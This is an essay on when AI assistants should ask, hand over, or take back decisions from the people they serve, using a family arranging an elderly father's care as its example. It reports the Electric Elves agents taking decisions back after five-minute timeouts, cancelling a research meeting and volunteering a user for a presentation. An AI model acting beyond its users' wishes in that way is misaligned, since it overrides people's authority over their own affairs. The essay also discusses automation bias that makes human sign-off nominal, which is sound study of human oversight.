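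McGrath also objects that people can test a weather forecaster against the weather, but have no independent access to moral facts with which to test a moral adviser. Sliwa replies that people can't test their own moral judgement that way either, so the objection gives them no reason to prefer their own judgement to a friend's.

Hills's points about virtue and moral worth concern human character, and it is unclear whether they apply to an assistant. The difference between a verdict and a reason still matters for an assistant, because it affects what it can do next.

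| What the daughter says | What the assistant learns | How far it can use this |
|---|---|---|
| "He was miserable in hospital." | A fact about her father | For any arrangement |
| "I would put his independence first." | Her preference | For choices that are hers, but not as evidence of her brother's view |
| "He couldn't get out if there were a fire." | A reason against locking the door | For similar cases, such as locked windows |
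| "It's all right to lock the door." | A moral verdict | For this door, as things stand now |

If the father stops wandering a month later, the assistant can't tell from the daughter's verdict alone whether the door should stay locked, so it would have to ask her again. If it also knew her reason, it could work out some of the answer itself, provided it applied the reason correctly.

Sliwa's defence of deference also gives an assistant reason to be cautious. The daughter may be tired of driving over every evening, which could bias her towards the locked door, and her brother may disagree with her. If so, her answer is weak evidence about what is right, and handing her the decision would have to be justified by her standing to make it. That standing is doubtful when the door would confine someone else.

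Sliwa distinguishes asking people what they believe from getting them to decide. In her example, Maria has no confidence in herself and leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa thinks this is troubling because Maria seems to have given up her agency. An assistant that hands over the decision about the father's care doesn't give up its agency in this way, because the decision was never its own. The daughter is more likely than the assistant to end up in Maria's position, if she gets into the habit of approving whatever it recommends.

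### When the person only signs

Suppose the assistant sends the daughter a twelve-page report that recommends the residential home and ends with a button marked "approve". She is at work and the report looks thorough, so she presses the button. This is formally a full handover, but in practice her father moves because of the assistant's opinion, and she takes the blame if the move goes badly.

A narrow question might have involved her more. The assistant could ask, "If he might fall again with nobody there, would he still want to stay at home?", which she can't answer without thinking about her father. Her judgement would then affect the outcome more, even though the assistant makes the final choice. Talking it over may also improve her own view. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding by working through a question with others, but not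 by simply deferring to them. Anyone who wants human values to shape the result therefore has a reason to prefer a well-aimed question to a handover in name only.

Experts with the final say can follow bad recommendations too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

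| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If three suggestions in ten are wrong, as in the main set, these rates give overall accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists and 71% for very experienced ones. Accepting every suggestion would give 70%. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of the system's errors, but they rejected or missed enough good suggestions to do worse than the system alone. Some of the gap between the two columns may come from differences between the images.

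This experiment shows that the right to overrule a system is a weak safeguard when people see its recommendation first. It doesn't show that narrow questions would have worked better, because nobody asked the radiologists any, and the uncertainty was about facts rather than values.

With a family's values, it is harder to tell whether people are deferring or simply agree. If the daughter approves the residential home, she may have done so without thinking, or she may have reached the same conclusion herself. If the stakes were low enough, a designer could test for deference by randomly varying the recommendation across families in similar situations. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% choose the residential home when the report recommends it and 30% choose it when the report recommends visiting carers. The recommendation then shifts the result by 50 percentage points, and these decisions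 would hardly count as handovers. If the figures were 57% and 53%, the families would mostly be making up their own minds. This is the tracking test again, but with the assistant's opinion changed instead of the family's reasons.

Defenders of handover can reply that the recommendation causes the trouble, and that a report can give the facts without one. Leaving it out would probably help, although the choice and order of facts can still steer people. A question such as "You'd want him to be safe, wouldn't you?" can steer them too.

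The objection also weakens the argument from responsibility more than the argument from authority. A patient who tells the doctor "whatever you think best" has still used the right to decide, because that right includes deciding carelessly or leaving it to someone else. But a person who never understood what they were approving is hard to hold responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that relying on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility, so adding an approval button may weaken the accountability it was meant to secure.

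### Nominal decisions in European law

This problem has come up in European law with credit scores. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

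Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee sign off whatever the computer produces. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the agency argued that it supplied only the score while the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

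The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency knows, but it would have no duty to explain. This resembles the case of the programmers, who understand the system, and the commanders, who are answerable for it.

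Under the judgment, the test is therefore how much the score affects the result, regardless of who formally decides. The judgment sets no threshold for cases where a score is one factor among several. Heavy reliance on a score is still allowed where an exception in Article 22 applies.

The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and criticises a European Commission proposal to change that structure. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council had agreed its position on the wider package and would now negotiate the final text.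 The existing Article 22 remains in force until those negotiations finish.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which deals more directly with human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are close to the tracing condition, but they don't generally require a person to make each decision.

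The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the human oversight duties themselves did not change. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
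|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An assistant that a family uses to compare care providers probably falls outside the high-risk rules, but a system that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for publicly funded home care would generally count as high-risk under Annex III. The people overseeing that system would have to know about automation bias and be able to reject its recommendations, but Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of its mistakes they must catch.

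## Combining questions, handovers and corrections over time

A family entitled to choose the father's care may not read the assistant's message for three days. An assistant that hands over a decision therefore needs a plan for what to do while it waits and if no answer comes. It can also hand over only part of the decision, or continue with other work in the meantime.

### The Electric Elves

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California used a team of software agents, the Electric Elves, to help with its meetings, presentations and lunch orders. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how each member of the group had an agent named Friday, which tracked its user's location and told the other agents whether the user would reach a meeting on time. Friday was uncertain about facts and plans, and the user usually knew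 more than it did.

The first version learned from users' past choices when to decide for itself and when to hand the decision to the user. After handing over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, so if the user was away from the desk, colleagues gathered in the meeting room and got no update.

The researchers then made Friday take the decision back if its user did not reply within five minutes. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third applied a rule it had learned correctly and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

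Scerri and colleagues replaced these fixed rules with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence in which the agent can hand over the decision, gain time and take the decision back. One plan was to ask the user, wait, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to gain time if the user had not replied.

### Working out a sequence

To compare sequences, let Q_p be the expected quality of the person's decision and Q_s the expected quality of the system's own. P(t) is the probability that the person decides at time t, and W(t) is the harm done by leaving the matter open until then. If the system hands over and takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility is

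EU = Σ_{t ≤ T} P(t) [Q_p − W(t)] + P(no decision by T) [Q_s − W(T)]

(Scerri and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum, because a reply can come at any moment.)

Suppose a neighbour can look after the father until Wednesday evening. On Monday morning the assistant hands the choice of arrangement to the family. Each day that the choice is still open, the family has a 50% chance of making it. The family's decision is worth 10 and the assistant's guess is worth 6. Waiting does no harm on Monday, but the total harm is 1 by Tuesday and 2 by Wednesday. From Thursday the father is alone, and the harm jumps to 20.

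If the assistant takes the decision back on Wednesday evening, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.125 × 8 + 0.125 × 4 = 8.75. It could instead book a temporary carer for Thursday and Friday to allow more time for the decision. The booking lowers utility by 0.5, and the harm then grows by only 1 a day.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Assistant decides on Monday | 6.00 |
| Hand over and wait indefinitely | 7.00 |
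| Hand over, then decide on Wednesday evening | 8.75 |
| Hand over, book a temporary carer on Wednesday evening, then decide on Friday evening | 8.88 |

Getting more time raises the value of the situation on Wednesday evening from 4 to 5. The value of the whole plan rises by only an eighth of that increase, because the family has usually decided by then.

If the assistant could renew the temporary carer at the same price as often as necessary, it should never take the decision back. The family would need two more days on average, so waiting would lose about a further 2.7, including the bookings, while guessing would lose 4. Scerri and colleagues derive a general rule that the system should take a decision back only if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. When the harm grows at a steady rate and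 the chance of a reply stays the same, that comparison never changes, so a system that was right to hand over should leave the decision with the person.

Office meetings are different, because waiting does harm at an increasing rate as more people sit in the room, and each postponement annoys them more than the last. The new agents therefore usually planned to decide for themselves in the end, and they could not postpone a meeting more than three times.

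The best plan also depends on how quickly people reply. Users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If the family had only a 10% chance of deciding each day, handing over until Wednesday would be worth 5.4, and by this calculation the assistant should decide on Monday.

The researchers' estimates for a small meeting show a similar pattern. When the user was in the office, deciding alone was worth 14.8, and handing the decision over and later taking it back was worth 41.9. Adding a postponement raised this only to 42.05. When the user was away from the department, adding a postponement lowered the value from 31.4 to 28.0. These figures come from rough guesses about reply times and harm, so the ranking of the plans is more informative than the exact values.

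Ten people used the agents from June to December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier disasters. There was no comparison group, and the developers were among the users, but seven months of daily use is better evidence than a simulation. Some people began coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

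### Decisions the system may not take back

In the equation, a slow reply counts in favor of the system deciding. That is acceptable for choosing a meeting time, but a family's slow reply doesn't take away a father's say in where he lives.

The Electric Elves dealt with this by letting users forbid certain actions in certain situations. The agent then looked for the best plan that respected the ban. Some users banned the agent from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them instead of acting. A family could let the assistant book temporary carers but forbid it to sign a long contract or give up the house. In the example, the assistant would then keep renewing the temporary carer, which is the best plan anyway as long as renewals stay cheap.

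Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend transfer-of-control methods for today's language model agents. They would extend these methods to take into account whether an action can be undone, what the agent has permission to do and how uncertain its tools are. They also caution that handing over a decision is ineffective if the person receiving it lacks the time, context or expertise to make it. A planned sequence does not solve that problem, although it could give the family time to visit the residential home.

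### Choosing from a short list

A system can also shorten the wait by handing over only part of a decision. Several arrangements fall between a clarifying question and a full handover, and each divides the decision differently.

| Form | What the person decides | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | Which of the listed options to take | What goes on the list |
| One step of a task | That step | When to hand it over, and all the other steps |
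| The rest of a task | Everything from a chosen point onwards | The earlier steps, and where that point is |
| An answer the system may correct | Nothing final | How to adjust the answer, and the result |

KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with a language model, popularised the short list. The model proposes several next actions and gives each a score. The robot keeps those whose score passes a threshold. If only one action is left, the robot takes it, and if several are left, a person picks one.

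The threshold comes from earlier cases in which the right action is known. Suppose that in 91 of 100 earlier families, the arrangement the family wanted had a score of at least 0.10. If the assistant lists every arrangement that scores at least 0.10 for a new family, the list has at least a 90% chance of including what they want, provided the new family resembles the earlier ones. If the scores are 0.45 for the residential home, 0.40 for visiting carers, 0.11 for the son's house and 0.04 for a flat with staff on call, the list contains the first three, including the son's house despite its low score.

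The 90% is an average over all families, so a family with unusual wishes could have a much lower chance of finding them on the list. The assistant is also most likely to miss a wrong arrangement for these families. KnowNo's robots could include "an option not listed here" among the choices, which lets the person reject the others. If the daughter picks that option and the assistant accepts whatever she then proposes, it has fully handed the decision over to her.

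Claude Code also often gives its users a short list of approaches to choose from. Choosing takes little effort, but the users' influence still depends on which options the system listed.

### Handing over one step, or the rest of the task

Long tasks often contain only one or two steps that the system can't do well. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, train a separate component, the rejector, to find them. In token-level deferral, the rejector decides at every step whether the system or the expert produces the next piece, and the system continues from what the expert adds. In one-time deferral, it instead picks a single point from which the expert finishes the task.

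For one-time deferral, the rejector looks for the point j with the lowest total

loss from the system's first steps + cost of having the expert finish from step j

Suppose arranging the father's care takes four steps, and the family makes no mistakes. The table gives invented figures for the assistant's expected loss from doing each step itself, and for the time the family would spend on it.

| Step | Assistant's expected loss | Family's time |
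|---|---|---|
| List the providers | 0.1 | 2 |
| Choose the arrangement | 4 | 1 |
| Choose the agency or home | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set the dates and hours | 0.3 | 1 |

The expected loss is 4.9 if the assistant does everything and 5 if the family does. The best single handover point is the choice of arrangement, which gives an expected loss of 0.1 + 3 = 3.1. Handing over only that choice and letting the assistant do the rest lowers the total to 1.9.

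Handing over an early step can also prevent later mistakes. A language model builds each part of its output on the previous parts, so one bad step can cause errors in the rest. For example, if the assistant has chosen the wrong arrangement, choosing an agency carefully won't help.

However, not every expert can supply a single step. Rayan and Tewari give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a set of cities. It can't name the next city on request, but it can complete a route that another program has begun. Families may have the same difficulty. The daughter might be unable to choose between the home and visiting carers until she has worked out who could visit and when, in which case she needs to take the remaining steps as well.

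In tests on route planning and news summaries, both kinds of partial deferral gave a better balance between accuracy and reliance on experts than passing on whole tasks. Those tests have measurable results and do not involve anyone's values. When values are involved, the earlier steps need closer checking than their small expected loss suggests. Just as the route program has to accept the cities already chosen, a family that takes over after the assistant has listed the providers inherits a list that leaves out the son's house, because the son is not a provider. The assistant should therefore let the family reopen the steps already completed.

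### Correcting an answer after receiving it

In the last of these forms, the person's answer doesn't settle anything by itself. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* studies a system that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and can buy an expert's forecast. Its final prediction is

Ŷ = M + Δ(M − h)

where M is the expert's answer, h is the system's own prediction and Δ is a correction that depends on how far apart they are. The system must fix the rule for the correction before it sees the answer.

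Suppose the system's own forecasts have an average squared error of 4. The expert follows the daily changes well but always forecasts 3 degrees too high, apart from random errors that add 1 to the average squared error, making it 3² + 1 = 10. These forecasts are worse than the system's own, so they are not worth buying if the system uses them unchanged. If the system subtracts 3 degrees from each one, the average squared error falls to 1. Adding a fee of 1 brings the total to 2, which is still lower than the system's own 4.

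The system has to learn the correction, and it can stop buying forecasts before it has learned enough to show that they are useful. If it has learned to subtract only 1 degree, the error is 2² + 1 = 5, and the fee brings the total to 6. The proposed method calculates how much of the past error might be due to unfinished learning, and it keeps buying as long as the expert's corrected forecasts could still prove good enough. On four test streams, it had a lower total of error and fees than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

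The assistant could apply the same formula to a daughter who scores her father's need for safety at 9 out of 10. If she tends to sound more worried than she is, the assistant might enter 7. Changing her score is much harder to justify than correcting the forecaster.

The main difference is that the method assumes the true outcome appears after every prediction, as it does on a thermometer, so the system can measure the expert's error without relying on the expert. No instrument later shows how much the daughter valued safety in March. The assistant can observe whether she complains or says she regrets the choice, but these are also her own statements, and she may have changed her mind since March. Care arrangements also come up too rarely for the assistant to learn a reliable correction for one family.

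The method also assumes that asking doesn't affect the outcome. Forecasting the weather doesn't change it, but a question about priorities may lead the daughter to form a new one. If she finds out that the assistant takes two points off her answers, she can add two points to the next one, which makes the learned correction wrong.

Correcting the daughter's score differs from correcting a temperature forecast, because her priorities are hers to decide. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people may legitimately rank values differently, so disagreement need not mean that anyone has made an error. An assistant that "corrects" her score towards what most families say would treat an unusual value as a bias.

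The assistant can still correct some of what she says. If she says the drive to her father's house takes 20 minutes and her calendar shows that it always takes 40, the assistant should plan for 40. It may also notice that she has said "any time is fine" three times and moved the appointment to the afternoon each time. Those changes are evidence of her preference, perhaps better than her words. The safest way to use them is to show her the pattern and ask whether to book afternoons from now on, so that she makes the correction herself.

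### How quickly a question loses its value

An assistant that postpones a question until the answer matters can avoid some questions entirely, but it may also build on a wrong guess in the meantime. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured the harm from such delays. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and gave it to the agent later, in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. The message came after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed. Because the agents could not ask questions, the results show the effect of timing alone.

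The missing information was sometimes the goal (what the agent should produce) and sometimes an input, such as which data to use. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real programs.

| Information arrives | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
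|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On the short tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through, while information about inputs lost value more slowly. The paper attributes this difference to commitment, since the goal affects every step from the beginning and an input affects only the steps that use it. An agent can also sometimes find an input by looking around.

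The paper also concludes that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. The program repair results do not support this, since information that arrived after 90% of the work still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 for goals and from 0.63 to 0.75 for inputs. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and some figures must be partly noise, because they show agents doing better with late information than with complete instructions, which is implausible. The clearest result is the steep early fall for goals on short tasks. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, agents mostly failed even with full instructions, so timing made little difference.

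In a separate test on those office tasks, the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, but the tendency to start work before asking about the goal is worth testing for in any agent.

All of this concerns what a task requires. For the father's care, the closest thing to a goal is whether he should stay in his house, so an assistant should ask about that before it compares agencies. The name of his pharmacy is an input and can wait. Late questions also do less harm when the work can be undone, as with REVOIR's correctable drafts.

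### Working while a question waits

An AI agent can ask a question early and keep working while it waits for a reply. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search its records for the answer or do work that doesn't require it. It can also send a question to a person who is only sometimes available, and keep searching or working until the reply comes. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws the question.

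Suppose the assistant needs to know which evenings the daughter can be with her father, and there is a 50% chance that her old emails contain the answer. One search will show whether they do. The penalty is 0.1 for the search and 1 for each period of delay, each question sent and each question answered. The daughter is available in half of all periods, and the assistant has one period of other work to do. These are the paper's figures, applied to the care case.

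If the assistant has to stop searching once it has asked, it should search first and ask only if it finds nothing. The expected cost is 3.60, and the daughter has to answer 50% of the time. If the assistant can withdraw a question, it should ask her at once. If she is available, she answers while it does the other work. Otherwise, it searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The expected cost falls to 3.55, but she has to answer 75% of the time.

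So a better plan can mean more questions for the person. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should not judge agents by how rarely they ask. But the gain here is tiny, and it disappears if the burden of answering is above 1.2 instead of 1. A designer who underestimates the burden on people even slightly would choose the plan that interrupts them more.

Whether an assistant should ask right away also depends on how much other work it has. If it has useful work to do while it waits for an answer, it should ask at once. Otherwise it should search first, because it would sit idle while waiting.

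When several agents share one person, the order in which the person answers their questions also matters. In one of the paper's examples, the agent on an urgent task A will probably find its answer in the records, while the agent on task B probably won't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. If a third task arrives that only the person can help with, the person should answer B's question first while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task. No fixed priority score for each task can produce this reversal. Wang and colleagues' method instead estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18 to 31% below that of three common rules.

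In the model, answers from the records and the person are always correct. This assumption is reasonable for the daughter's free evenings but less so for values. An email from two years ago may say that her father must never go into a home, but she may have written it before his fall. If the assistant finds that email and quietly withdraws its question, she loses the chance to say that she has changed her mind. The assistant should leave the question open and add what it found.

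### When silence may count as an answer

Some systems attach a default to the question, so that work can continue if nobody replies. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) sets out a draft standard for recording how people and AI agents work together. In this standard, a question called a whisper has a list of possible answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies in time.

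One of their illustrations is close to a question of values. An employee asks a company's information bot whether parental leave covers adoption, and the written policy doesn't say. The bot asks the personnel team whether to treat adoption like a birth and offers three answers, "yes", "no" and "decide case by case". The last is the default if nobody answers by five o'clock. Someone picks "yes" within 30 seconds, and the bot stores this as policy for future questions.

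The default is well chosen because it leaves the decision to people. A default of "no" would have created a rule against adoptive parents just because staff were busy one afternoon. Storing the "yes" is more doubtful, since one person's quick tap now decides every later case.

Silence can be weak evidence of what people want. Suppose the assistant writes, "I will book the visiting carers on Friday unless you object", and it is 60% sure that the family wants them. A family that agrees stays silent. A family that disagrees objects only if someone reads the message in time and takes the trouble to reply. If the chance of that is r, the probability that a silent family agrees is

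0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 (1 − r))

With r at 90%, silence raises the assistant's confidence from 60% to 94%. With r at 50%, confidence rises to 75%, and if nobody saw the message, it stays at 60%. The assistant often can't tell these cases apart. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the user has read the email.

Even at 94% confidence, the assistant has only a good prediction of what the family would say. For silence to count as consent, the family should at least know that the assistant will treat it as a yes, and have enough time and an easy way to say no. Someone who agreed last month that the assistant may reorder groceries unless told otherwise has met these conditions, so they are using their authority when they stay silent this week. If someone is silent because they missed a message while visiting a hospital, they have not consented.

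The silent person must also be the one entitled to decide. If the father is able to object, his daughter's silence doesn't count as consent to a locked door on his behalf. His own silence means little if he has trouble following the message. Shahid and colleagues require their protocol to distinguish silence from an explicit statement that someone should not decide. The assistant should use this distinction by turning to the father if the daughter writes, "This isn't up to me", and trying to reach her another way if she writes nothing.

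On a question of values, a default should normally keep the choice open. If nobody has answered by Wednesday evening, the assistant can renew the temporary carer, tell the family and ask again. It shouldn't record the family as having chosen carers over the residential home. Leaving the father alone would be dangerous, so the assistant can't do nothing. If no temporary carer is available, it should take the safest step that the family can still reverse, such as a short stay in the residential home if he is willing, and keep his house as it is.
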